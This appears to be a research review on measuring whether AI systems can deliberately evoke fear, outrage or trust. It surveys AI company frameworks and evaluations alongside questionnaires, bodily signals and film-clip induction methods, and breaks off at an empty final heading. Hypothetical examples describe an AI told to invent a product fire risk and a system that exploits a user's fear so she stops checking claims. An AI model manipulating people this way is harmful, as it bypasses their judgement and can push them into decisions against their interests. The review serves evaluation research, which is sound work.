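# Measuring whether AI systems can deliberately evoke chosen emotions in people

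## What is being measured, and who wants it measured

An emotion induction is a procedure meant to produce a particular emotion in a person for a short time. Psychologists have used film clips, music and stories for decades to induce emotions, often to study how fear or sadness affects thinking. Now that so many people talk to AI systems every day, researchers and governments want to know whether such a system, when instructed, could frighten people, outrage them or win their trust reliably enough to give its user a means of manipulating them. Anyone who builds a test for this must first decide what to record.

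Suppose a company instructs an AI system to make readers afraid of a competitor's baby monitor. The system writes that the battery can overheat beside a sleeping child, and describes a nursery filling with smoke. One reader notices that the text gives no model number, recall notice or source. She feels angry at the AI for using her baby to sell her something, but she isn't afraid. A week later she buys a different monitor anyway, because it is cheaper.

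Suppose a company asks for a message that evokes fear (the target emotion), and a customer who reads it feels anger (the felt emotion) but buys the product. A researcher who reads only the text will find an emotional appeal, meaning wording that seems designed to evoke an emotion, whether or not anyone feels it. A researcher who asks the customer will learn that she felt anger, and one who looks only at what she bought will conclude that the message worked. An emotional appeal, a felt emotion and a change in belief or behavior can each occur without the others. A lab report with one number out of range can terrify a patient without containing any emotional appeal, and people change their minds every day over a price or a fact without feeling much. So a score for wording can't replace a score for feeling, and neither can replace a record of what people went on to believe or do, unless someone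 has shown that they are correlated.

Of the three, the feeling is the hardest to measure, and a sceptic could fairly say that if the worry is AI talking people into bad decisions, researchers should count the bad decisions instead. One reason to measure the feeling anyway is that fear is itself a harm. A parent who lies awake listening for a fire has lost a night's sleep even if she buys nothing. Another is that each decision concerns one topic, while someone who can raise fear at will might use it to influence decisions about a monitor, a vaccine or a candidate. That second reason is only a hypothesis. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reported for the AI company Google DeepMind that an AI's success at influencing people in one domain did not predict its success in another, and the ability to frighten people may also vary by domain.

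Psychologists mostly use "emotion" to mean a short-lived reaction to something in particular, such as fear of the battery or anger at the AI. An emotion usually combines a feeling with changes in the body and an urge to act, such as getting away or hitting back. A mood lasts longer and has no clear object, so someone can be irritable all afternoon without being irritated at anything. The difference matters in a test because a reader who arrives in a bad mood may report anger that the AI didn't cause. Trust is an attitude, a readiness to rely on someone, and it can last for years without any particular feeling.

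### When evoking an emotion is manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it works by removing a person's options.

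That line does not separate facts from emotions. King comes close to drawing it there, contrasting an AI model that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a choice that harms their health. But the second person also ends up less informed and worse off than the first, and changing those details would change the verdict. If an AI system tells a man with crushing chest pain that he may be having a heart attack and could die if he waits until morning, it will frighten him, and it should. The baby monitor message is manipulative because the company has no evidence of a fault and wants the reader to act as though it did.

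Almost everyone would agree about those two cases. The disagreement is over why they differ, and it decides the harder ones.

One approach is to judge emotional influence by the state it leaves a person in. Akbulut and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Robert Noggle the idea that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state". If that is what makes manipulation wrong, fear can be faulty or sound, much as a belief can be false or true. Fear of a real heart attack is sound, while fear of an invented battery fire is faulty, and so is panic over a real but tiny risk. This view is attractive because it treats emotions as part of understanding. A man who grasped that he might die tonight and felt nothing would have missed something about his situation. The view's weakness is that somebody has to decide how much fear a one-in-ten-thousand chance of fire deserves before anyone can call a reader's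 fear excessive.

The other answer is that manipulation means bypassing a person's judgement, even if the resulting fear fits the facts. Suppose an AI system has learned that a certain user stops checking claims when she is frightened, so it opens every true warning with the most harrowing story it can find. Her fear may be no greater than the danger warrants, but the system has put her in a state where she would have believed a false warning just as easily. That seems objectionable, but plenty of innocent influence also bypasses judgement. Someone who shouts "Stop!" at a pedestrian stepping in front of a bus leaves no time for reflection, and nobody calls it manipulation. A defender of this view can reply that the shout hides nothing and that the pedestrian will endorse it a second later. That is a fair reply, but it makes the verdict depend largely on openness and later endorsement, so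 a test would need to examine those too.

Definitions also differ on whether harmful manipulation must lead to a bad outcome. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, which manipulation always causes because it disrespects a person's ability to decide, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and the change runs against the person's interests. An AI system that scares a smoker into quitting with an invented statistic causes process harm and perhaps no outcome harm. King's plainer definition, written for the same company in the same year, describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. The smoker's case would count as harmful manipulation under Akbulut's definition but probably not under King's.

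Under all of these views, a fear score alone can't show whether an AI system manipulated someone, because a true warning and an invented one could raise fear equally. A researcher also has to record whether the threat was real, what the system concealed, and whether the person had a fair chance to check.

### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Three more terms describe what a test can establish about the AI system. Capability is what the system can bring about when someone instructs it and sets it up to do so. Propensity is how often it tries, with or without instruction. Efficacy is how much the attempt changes the person's feelings, beliefs or actions.

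The baby monitor story supplies a little evidence on each. The system tried to frighten the reader because the company told it to, so the story doesn't show how often it would try this unprompted. Its efficacy with this reader was nil for fear and considerable for anger. The story shows very little about capability, since a better prompt, a longer conversation or a reader who knew less about batteries might have produced the fear the company wanted. The AI company OpenAI makes a similar allowance when it tests for dangers. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff treat a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

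Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people and found that the frequency of manipulative behaviour (propensity) did not consistently predict its success (efficacy). They measured efficacy as changes in belief and behaviour, so the study leaves open how well the number of fear appeals predicts fear itself. A reliable link would be useful because counting fear appeals in a transcript costs far less than recruiting people.

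### Who asks for such measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, comes closest to asking about feelings. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's work, Anna Gausen defines influence as an AI system convincing a person to take an action or hold a belief they otherwise wouldn't have, or "to feel something they wouldn't have otherwise felt". By that definition, the AI influenced the angry reader, although in a way its operator never intended. The risks covered in the institute's *Our Research Agenda* include one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems and influence on users' "thoughts, feelings, or behaviours" that is too subtle for them to notice.

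The AI Security Institute's working categories are narrower than its definition. Gausen divides influence into deception (deliberately misinforming a user), persuasion (convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions) and relationship-seeking (encouraging users to treat the AI as a social partner). Attachment fits under relationship-seeking. Fear and outrage have no category of their own and would be covered mainly as ways to persuade people. The institute's large persuasion experiments, which tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people, were about political issues.

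Gausen's position on method, though, supports measuring feelings. Automated tests are the most common because teams can run them regularly, but they capture only the model's side of the exchange. The effect on users depends on who they are, how long the conversation lasts and where it takes place. Gausen therefore calls randomised controlled trials the gold standard for measuring psychological outcomes. These trials randomly assign people to different versions of an AI system. Gausen sets out a research programme, however, and it does not require developers to measure felt emotion.

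Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) includes harmful manipulation among its "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the manipulation level if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings that the company has identified, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. The company calls this level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

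That wording doesn't mention feelings. A model that could terrify anyone within five minutes without changing their opinions or conduct would stay below the threshold, while one that used dry statistics to change what people think or do could cross it. Fear matters here as one possible way to cause such changes, but applying the threshold doesn't require measuring fear.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices. Akbulut and colleagues read it as forbidding subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Felt distress might be evidence of such harm, but the ban does not specify any measure of emotion. An ordinary experiment could not test the legal threshold directly, because researchers may not inflict significant harm on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues instead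 measured much smaller outcomes and treated them as indicators.

The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models bears more directly on testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company policies, reports that signatories commit to identifying large-scale or "systemic" risks through a structured process that considers the model's capabilities. Harmful manipulation is one of the risks they have to consider. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like Article 5, defines it mainly by harmful outcomes. A signatory could therefore comply without asking people how they felt.

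OpenAI has moved away from testing for persuasion before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a rulebook for severe risks, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring of how people use the models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's reasoning that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and required society-wide solutions. OpenAI also said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. In August 2026 it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach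 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Manipulation returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy the EU code and a California law. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation there as a systemic risk, describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and gives election interference and influence operations as examples. It sets out three tiers of rising capability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluating models beforehand. This argument has some merit, since an influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and repetition that no laboratory reproduces. But logs of real use have no comparison group, and they record what people typed, which may be a poor guide to what they felt.

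OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. Other language models grade the replies, and the score is the share that complies with OpenAI's policy. On a set of deliberately hard cases, the score rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version of the model to 0.976 for the October version. By the August update described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company was also scoring every reply in longer conversations with simulated users. These conversations provide useful evidence about how the model behaves with someone who seems to be growing dependent, but they don't measure dependence, because a simulated user has no attachment to measure. OpenAI also checked the update in live use and saw no increase in undesirable responses on emotional reliance, but that check also assessed the model's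 replies, not users' attachment.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took up manipulation in a similar way. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the California law, it listed the risks as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its later description of the framework adds harmful manipulation but mentions no emotional outcome. Anthropic tests Claude's behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports on user wellbeing and on an "agentic influence campaign" evaluation, which scores how well a model can plan and run a covert influence operation. Anthropic ran this evaluation on a variant with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not mask ability. The variant scored above Claude Opus 5 and just below Claude Mythos 5.1, both earlier models. Because the operation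 is simulated, the score measures skill at running a campaign, not whether its messages would evoke fear, anger or any other emotion in a real reader.

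## How to tell what a person feels

To find out whether a message frightened a reader, a researcher can ask her, record signals from her body, film her face or watch what she does next. All of these methods can show that she is upset, but few show whether she is scared or furious. The difference matters because an AI system told to evoke fear has failed if it makes her furious instead.

### Dimensions and separate emotions

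Psychologists describe feelings in two main ways. One uses dimensions, usually valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is, from drowsy to wound up). The other uses discrete emotions such as fear, anger and sadness, each with its own typical causes and urges. The dimensions easily separate boredom from terror, which are both unpleasant but far apart on arousal. Fear and anger are harder to separate this way because both are unpleasant and highly arousing. But fear usually comes with an urge to withdraw and anger with an urge to approach, as Harmon-Jones, Bastian and Harmon-Jones (2016) explain in *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire*.

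*How does this make you feel?* (Zhang, Yu and Barrett, 2014) compared four ways of changing the feelings of 38 students. To create an unpleasant, highly aroused state, the researchers chose material that elicits anger or anxiety, and the students rated only pleasantness and arousal, each from 1 to 9. Those scales were reasonable for studying unpleasant feeling in general, but they may not distinguish fear from anger in a test of an AI system told to cause fear. A frightened reader and an outraged one could both answer 2 for pleasantness and 8 for arousal, and the tester would count both as successes.

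Researchers disagree about what emotions are. On the classical view, a few basic emotions evolved to deal with recurring situations, and each has its own bodily pattern. Constructionists hold that the brain makes an emotion by interpreting the state of the body in a particular situation, so two episodes of anger may have little in common physically. This doesn't mean replacing fear and anger with valence and arousal. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), who are constructionists themselves, write in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* that no constructionist theory has claimed that two dimensions capture every important difference between emotions. A tester can therefore ask about fear and anger separately without taking a side, but a tester who hopes to detect fear with a heart monitor has to take a side on whether fear has its own bodily pattern.

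### Questionnaires

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) is among the most popular questionnaires in psychology. People rate 20 words from 1 to 5, and the researcher adds up the ratings for the ten positive words and the ten negative words separately. The negative words include "scared" and "afraid" as well as "hostile" and "irritable". If one reader of the baby monitor message gives 5 to the two fear words and 1 to the two anger words, and another does the reverse, they can end up with the same negative total.

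The choice of words on the PANAS causes further problems. Its developers wanted positive and negative scores that varied independently, so they dropped words that didn't fit, including "happy", "sad" and "angry". They kept "alert" and "attentive" as positive words, though both also describe someone facing a threat. Positive scores can even rise when people get angry. Harmon-Jones and colleagues say they were misled by the scale in an earlier experiment. People who wrote about their own death showed no change on the PANAS, and the researchers argued that emotion therefore played no part in the results, reasoning they now call flawed.

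The Self-Assessment Manikin replaces words with cartoon figures. One row runs from unhappy to happy and another from calm to agitated, and people mark the figure that matches how they feel. It takes seconds and needs little reading, but it has no figure for fear or anger. A study of motion sickness in virtual reality, *Emotions are associated with the genesis of visually induced motion sickness*, used these two rows with nine answer points each. To cover specific emotions, it also asked people how angry, fearful or sad they felt.

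Harmon-Jones and colleagues built the Discrete Emotions Questionnaire (DEQ) to distinguish such emotions. They first asked 337 people to recall an emotional event and name what they had felt, so that the questionnaire would use ordinary people's words. After two more rounds of testing, they settled on four words for each of eight emotions. The fear words are terror, scared, fear and panic, and the anger words are anger, mad, pissed off and rage. People rate each word from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("an extreme amount"), and the score for an emotion is the average of its four ratings. The four ratings for each emotion agree closely. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this agreement with a maximum of 1, is at least 0.92 for fear and 0.94 for anger.

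In the last round, 491 people looked at photographs. Photos of dangerous animals and weapons produced an average of 3.52 for fear and 2.96 for anger, while photos of militants burning an American flag produced 2.63 for fear and 3.54 for anger. So the questionnaire can separate the two emotions. But reactions to the "fear photos" were mixed, because they also produced more anger than photos of beaches, which scored 1.23.

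The animals and weapons scored even higher for anxiety, at 3.70. That doesn't prove that people were more anxious than afraid, because a mildly frightened person will give strong words like "terror" and "panic" low ratings but easily agree with "worry" and "nervous", which are on the anxiety list. This problem affects any hit rate, the share of people in whom the target emotion is stronger than every other emotion measured. A frightened reader could count as a hit if the questionnaire omits anxiety but a miss if it includes it, so a tester should decide beforehand whether to count fear and anxiety as one emotion.

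Researchers can also lose the detail that the DEQ collects by combining its scores. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Influence of Setting and Meaning*, a study of virtual reality environments, added the scores for anger, disgust, fear, anxiety and sadness into one negative total. This was suitable for measuring overall change, but the total can't distinguish fear from outrage any better than the PANAS can.

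A simpler tool is a slider from 0 to 100 under a question such as "How afraid do you feel right now?" With one slider for each emotion, a researcher can ask after every few messages of a chat. But a single question gives a noisy measurement, because if someone interprets a word unusually, there are no other answers to average out the error. Harmon-Jones and colleagues cite research suggesting that two to four questions per emotion give the best balance between reliability and boredom. Having a hundred steps on the slider doesn't solve this, since someone who answers 62 might have answered 55 a moment later, and two people who feel equally afraid may answer 60 and 30.

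Small changes in wording can also change which emotion people report. In the first round of the DEQ's development, 37 people recalled a time when they were in danger. When asked for the one word that best named their emotion, 18 wrote "fear". When asked how they would complete "I am so ..." to a close friend, they most often wrote "angry" (12 times, against 7 for "scared"). Anger probably came up because 20 of the 37 stories involved somebody who was to blame, so people had felt both emotions.

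### Signals from the body

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. *Emotional Induction Through Music* (Ribeiro, Santos and colleagues, 2019) measured this by applying a constant half volt through electrodes on two fingers and averaging the conductance over each minute. Other researchers count brief peaks instead. In this study, conductance rose during both happy and sad music. It stayed up even after people said, about two minutes into the recovery period, that their feelings had returned to neutral. Skin conductance is thus a fair sign of arousal but a poor guide to which emotion someone feels, or whether they still feel it.

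Researchers usually record heart rate with electrodes on the chest and compare it with the rate during a resting period. Heart rate rises in fear and anger, but also when someone talks or shifts in a chair. It can fall when people pay close attention to something unpleasant. An alarming message might therefore slow a reader's heart at first and speed it up later, and the average could show almost no change.

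Pupils widen with arousal, and a camera can track them without contact. They also widen in dim light and during mental effort, so the effect of a dark screen or a difficult paragraph can be mistaken for emotion. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis, groups pupil size with skin conductance as a sign of arousal and describes heart rate as a sign of valence. The claim about heart rate looks doubtful, because Siegel and colleagues found that heart rate rose in happiness as well as in fear, anger and sadness.

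### Do emotions have bodily signatures?

If fear had a bodily pattern of its own, a researcher could detect fear without asking the person. Siegel and colleagues looked for such patterns in 202 laboratory studies. For each emotion, they calculated how far each bodily measure moved from its resting level, in standard deviations.

| Change from rest | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.49 | 0.52 |
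| Skin conductance level | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Skin conductance peaks | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Breathing rate | 0.91 | 1.47 |

None of the changes was specific to one emotion. Studies of the same emotion also disagreed. For heart rate in fear, about 83% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

A pattern might still exist across many signals at once, so they trained a computer program to sort 241 results into five emotions and a neutral category. It got 76 right (31.5%), one more than if it had answered "anger" every time. It did best on anger, with 46 of 75 correct, but largely because it guessed anger so often. Of the 37 fear results, it labelled 4 as fear and 11 as anger.

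This is strong evidence against a simple test for fear. It is weaker evidence about what a full recording of one person might show, because the program sorted the average results of whole studies. Most of those studies had recorded only a few signals, so the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values.

Defenders of distinct patterns reply, among other things, that laboratory procedures often evoke emotions too weakly for the patterns to appear. Siegel and colleagues attribute this argument to the psychologist Robert Levenson. It may be correct, but it doesn't help much with testing an AI system, since an ethical test has to keep fear mild.

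Another reply is that some studies did tell emotions apart. Kragel and Labar (2013), in *Multivariate pattern classification reveals autonomic and experiential representations of discrete emotions*, recorded heart, breathing, skin and stomach activity while people experienced six emotions, including fear and anger, in response to films and music. A program identified the emotion from these signals 58.0% of the time, well above chance. Siegel and colleagues answer that another team used the same clips and methods but found different patterns separating the emotions. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* adds that researchers in such studies tend to pick material that separates the emotions as cleanly as possible. A program that does well on such material may do much worse on a rambling chat.

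A more recent reply is that averaging hides the patterns. Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, tracked the bodily signals of 45 older adults second by second during five video clips. They found five short-lived bodily states, each most common during a different clip. The leading state filled 67% to 100% of each clip when they averaged the signals across people, but only 24% to 45% in individuals. The study didn't include fear or anger. It also used only one clip per emotion, so a pattern might belong to the clip instead of the emotion, although the researchers ruled out brightness, contrast and sound as explanations. The time people spent in a state was also unrelated to how strongly they reported feeling the emotion, which is a serious weakness for measuring intensity.

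Even if the defenders are right about the science, no existing bodily test can confirm that a particular reader felt fear rather than outrage. *Automated classification of conversation valence and arousal using autonomic nervous system responses* (2026) tested a program that used two people's bodily signals to tell which of four kinds of conversation they were having. The program was right 51.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for human observers and 79.5% for the pairs' own reports. Its accuracy fell to 43.1% without measures of how far the partners' bodies were in step, and those measures cannot be taken when one partner is an AI system.

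### Faces and actions

Electrodes on the face can pick up muscle activity too slight to see. Researchers most often record the muscle that draws the brows together in a frown and the one that pulls the mouth into a smile. Siegel and colleagues left these measures out of their analysis, partly because the two muscles mostly show whether a feeling is pleasant. Video shows more detail, such as the raised brows and wide eyes of a full expression of fear, or the lowered brows and hard stare of anger. But someone alone with a screen may be afraid and barely move her face, or frown because the print is small.

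*Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) argues that faces carry information about specific emotions. A program sorted people's facial signals into five emotions, and the researchers tested how well the people's own ratings of valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation) predicted its output. The ratings explained only about 9% to 14% of the output, which fits the idea that faces show more than valence and arousal. But random errors by the program would also make its output hard to predict, so the low figure supports this idea only to the extent that the program identifies emotions correctly.

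Actions are the easiest thing to observe but often the hardest to interpret, because different emotions can lead to the same action. A frightened reader may close the page or unplug the monitor, but an angry reader may unplug it too. An outraged reader may share the story, write a complaint or give up some of her own money to see the company fined, but a reader who is afraid for her friends may also share the story. Harmon-Jones and colleagues note that anger can even go with withdrawal when it is mixed with anxiety. Behaviour is therefore weak evidence of which emotion a person felt, though it is indispensable for finding out whether the emotion had consequences.

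### Fear, outrage and trust as targets

To feel fear, a person must judge that something could harm her or someone she cares about. To prompt memories of fear, Harmon-Jones and colleagues asked people to recall being in danger and unsure whether they could cope. Anxiety concerns vaguer or more distant threats. A possible battery fire falls somewhere between the two, so both are worth measuring.

Outrage is anger combined with a judgement of moral wrong and a wish to punish. Someone who swears at a jammed printer is angry but not outraged. A judge may condemn a fraud and hand down a long sentence without feeling angry. A woman whose brother lied to her may be furious and think he did wrong, yet have no wish to punish him. A test that records only anger would wrongly count the person at the printer as outraged, and one that records only condemnation would wrongly count the judge.

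A tester could ask about each part with the items below, answered from 1 (not at all) to 7 (an extreme amount). The feeling words come from the DEQ. The other items are examples that a researcher would have to try out before using them.

| Part | Fear | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | "Right now I feel scared." | "Right now I feel angry." |
| Judgement | "This could seriously harm me or my family." | "What the company did was morally wrong." |
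| Urge | "I want to get away from this or protect myself." | "The people responsible should be punished." |

It's better to report the three parts separately than to average them, because an average could give a high outrage score to someone who strongly condemns what happened but feels nothing. The tester should also ask what the reader is afraid of and who she is angry with, because an operator might want outrage at the manufacturer but produce anger at the AI.

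People will often feel fear and outrage together. In the DEQ's third round, people who imagined sheltering from a tornado averaged 4.96 for fear and 1.97 for anger, while those who imagined an intruder in the house averaged 5.23 and 3.58. Two scenarios aren't enough to establish the cause, but a threat probably provokes more anger when someone is to blame for it. An AI system that warns of a company's negligence would then have difficulty evoking fear alone.

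Trust doesn't fit this scheme well. Psychologists usually class it as an attitude with an emotional component, but Robert Plutchik listed it among eight basic emotions, alongside fear and anger. A test that treats trust as readiness to rely on someone or something needs to specify whom or what the person would rely on, for what purpose, and at what risk to themselves, since someone may trust a chatbot with a recipe but not with a diagnosis. Researchers can measure that readiness with questionnaires or by observing whom people rely on, and record feelings of warmth or safety separately.

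### Why researchers still ask

Only the person who feels an emotion has direct access to it. To show that a pulse or a facial movement indicates fear, researchers must first find out who was afraid, and they usually do so by asking. Questions also cost little, and thousands of people can answer them at home, where most people talk to AI systems.

Self-report also seems to be more accurate. Kragel and Labar could identify the emotion 88.2% of the time from participants' answers, compared with 58.0% from their bodily responses. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because researchers often choose film clips based on earlier viewers' reports of fear or sadness, which gives self-report an advantage over any other measure.

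Self-reports can be inaccurate. Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly (psychologists call such cues demand characteristics), or may be embarrassed to admit that a chatbot scared them. Their ratings may also reflect how flattering a word sounds. Harmon-Jones and colleagues describe a study in which people rated how well various words described them in general, including pairs with opposite meanings but similar appeal, such as "proud" and "humble". The main pattern in the answers correlated at 0.96 with how desirable the words were. This effect may be weaker when people report a sudden fright rather than their general view of themselves, but it is still a reason not to take ratings at face value.

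Bodily signals are harder to fake than self-reports, so they are a useful check on them. But when the two disagree, the signals don't settle which is right. A reader who reports panic while her skin conductance stays flat may be exaggerating, or she may be one of the people whose skin conductance hardly ever changes.

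## How psychologists validate an emotion induction

Suppose a reader finishes the baby monitor message and rates her fear at 5 out of 7. She may have been frightened before she read it, she may give most things a 5, or she may have guessed that the researcher wanted her to be afraid and answered accordingly. Psychologists who induce emotions have faced this problem for decades. They too mostly have no better measure than a questionnaire, so they try to design their experiments to rule out these explanations.

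### The main procedures

Film clips are popular because they hold people's attention and every participant sees the same thing. Most last a few minutes. Researchers also use photographs, often from a standard library with published ratings, and sometimes add music. Music can also work alone. Ribeiro and colleagues played three minutes of Albinoni's Adagio to induce sadness and three minutes of a Brandenburg concerto to induce happiness.

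Other procedures ask participants to recall an emotional event from their own lives, such as one that made them angry, and relive it in as much detail as they can. Zhang and colleagues gave students ten minutes to write down their angriest experience, recorded them reading it aloud, and played the recording back to them. A memory matters to the person in a way that a film clip may not, but each participant gets a different induction, and some may recall a traumatic event.

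In 1968 the psychologist Emmett Velten asked people to read sentences about themselves, such as "I have too many bad things in my life", and to try to feel the mood the sentences suggested. A control group read plain facts, for example about Utah. Of the older procedures, these "Velten statements" are the most similar to a message an AI system might write. Their obvious weakness is that someone who has just read fifteen gloomy sentences may tick "sad" because they have gloomy ideas in mind, without feeling sad.

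Researchers can also provoke people, for instance by harassing them during a task. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that compared four ways of causing anger: a film, a stressful interview, punishment and harassment. People reported about the same anger with all four, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown that the interview and the harassment, which involved personal contact, caused stronger bodily reactions.

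### Baselines, controls and checks

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows the usual steps. They randomly assigned students to a pleasant or an unpleasant group, so that cheerful people couldn't all choose the same one. Each student went through four procedures in random order: recalling an event to music, imagining a recorded story (in the unpleasant version, somebody cuts in line), watching pictures with music, and adopting the facial expression, posture and voice of an emotion. A neutral version of the same procedure followed each one, to bring the student back to normal. The students rated their feelings before and after every induction.

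The researchers first confirmed that ratings were similar before each procedure, since a student still upset from one induction has less room to become more upset during the next. They then ran two manipulation checks, which test whether a procedure produced the intended state. The first compared ratings before and after each induction, and the second compared ratings after the emotional version with ratings after the neutral one. The second check is more convincing because people also get bored, tired or more relaxed during an experiment, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate those changes from the effect of the procedure.

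All four procedures passed. Pictures with music worked best for unpleasant feelings, but that group had only 18 people, so the ranking could easily change in another sample.

To compare results across experiments, psychologists divide the difference between two average ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's ratings vary. With a small correction for sample size, the result is Hedges' *g*. If readers of a frightening message rate their fear at 4 on average, readers of a neutral one rate theirs at 3, and the standard deviation is 1, *g* is about 1. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

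### Gross and Levenson's films

A large *g* for unpleasantness doesn't show that a film causes fear rather than anger. The psychologists James Gross and Robert Levenson addressed this problem in a 1995 study that researchers have often copied. They wanted films that would each reliably produce one of eight states: amusement, anger, contentment, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and a neutral state.

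Researchers reviewed more than 250 films over five years. They then showed 78 clips to 494 English-speaking viewers, according to *A New Standardized Emotional Film Database for Asian Culture* (Deng, Yang and Zhou, 2017). *Emotion Elicitation Effect of Films in a Japanese Sample* (Sato, Noguchi and Yoshikawa) reports that the viewers rated what they had felt on 16 emotion scales.

Gross and Levenson calculated an intensity and a hit rate for each clip. Intensity was the average rating of the target emotion. The hit rate was the share of viewers who rated the target emotion at least one point higher than every other emotion. For a fear clip, a viewer who rated fear 6 and nothing else above 5 counted as a hit, but one who rated both fear and anger 6 did not.

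Intensity and hit rate come in different units, so they can't simply be added. Gross and Levenson first normalised each, by expressing it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average clip, and then added the two:

success index = (intensity − average intensity) ÷ standard deviation of intensity + (hit rate − average hit rate) ÷ standard deviation of hit rate

Suppose the candidate clips for fear have an average intensity of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and an average hit rate of 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Here are two invented clips:

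| | Intensity | Hit rate | Success index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 6.5 | 40% | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Clip B | 5.5 | 80% | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |

Clip A frightens people more, but most of its viewers feel something else at least as strongly, so Clip B is the better choice. Gross and Levenson kept the two best clips for each of the eight states. These 16 clips worked well for seven of the states and less well for fear.

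The index ranks clips only within one pool, so a clip that scores 2.0 among weak clips may evoke its emotion less well than one that scores 0 among strong clips. For the same reason, a tester could not compare the index for AI messages in one study with the index for films in another. Giving intensity and hit rate equal weight is also a choice, and a tester concerned mainly with terror might give intensity more weight. When researchers pick the best 16 of 78 clips, some are picked partly by luck, so the chosen clips should do a little worse with new viewers.

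The hit rate and the average intensity are worth reporting separately, because a clip can have a high hit rate but evoke only a weak feeling. In *The Dissociable Effects of Induced Positive and Negative Moods on Cognitive Flexibility*, a sad clip had a hit rate of 93.75%, but the average sadness was only 4.33 on a nine-point scale. *Evaluating and Validating Emotion Elicitation Using English and Arabic Movie Clips* reports a similar result with Saudi viewers. Every English clip evoked its target emotion more strongly than any other, but only the clips for sadness and disgust averaged above 5 out of 10.

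### Emotions that are hard to induce alone

Anger is the hardest emotion to induce reliably. In *Film clips and narrative text as subjective emotion elicitation techniques* (2017), 70 people watched six clips for each of five states and named the emotion they felt. In every category except anger, 85% of viewers named the intended emotion for at least two clips, but for anger they did so for only one. In a pilot study, *Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions*, viewers picked the intended label 98% of the time for happiness and 84% for anger. Fear and surprise also did worse than happiness, sadness and disgust.

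Deng and colleagues showed 64 Asian film clips to 110 Chinese students and reported a total hit rate of 99%. But they calculated it differently from Gross and Levenson, by asking students for the one word that best described the emotion of the film. A student can see that a film is about injustice without feeling angry, so this question comes close to measuring the film's tone. The students' ratings on a nine-point scale were much more mixed. The anger clips averaged 5.3 for disgust and 4.0 for sadness, and the fear clips averaged 4.6 for disgust.

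The content of the anger clips suggests why. In one, people walk past an injured girl without helping. In another, children ignore their dead father and think only of his property. Most viewers would have reason to feel anger, disgust and sadness at once. A clip that evokes anger with less of the other two emotions might need to show a wrong without a victim to pity.

Carefully chosen clips can evoke a target emotion selectively. Hewig, Hagemann and colleagues showed 38 people 16 emotional clips from earlier studies and found at least two that did so for each of five emotions, including anger and fear.

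Even a well-tested clip can evoke different emotions in different audiences. *Wesleyan's Film Studies Assists Sanislow's Lab in Mood Induction Studies* (2015) reports that a scene from *Bambi* that researchers had long used to induce sadness made Wesleyan students angry. Sato and colleagues showed eight of Gross and Levenson's films to 31 Japanese viewers and found that the films also evoked non-target emotions. So researchers can't substitute a published hit rate for a manipulation check on their own participants.

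A hit rate also loses information, because a viewer who rates fear 9 and anger 1 counts the same as one who rates them 3 and 2. *Tearjerkers may leave some eyes dry* avoids this by scoring specificity as the distance between a person's rating of the target emotion and their ratings of the other emotions.

### How large the effects are

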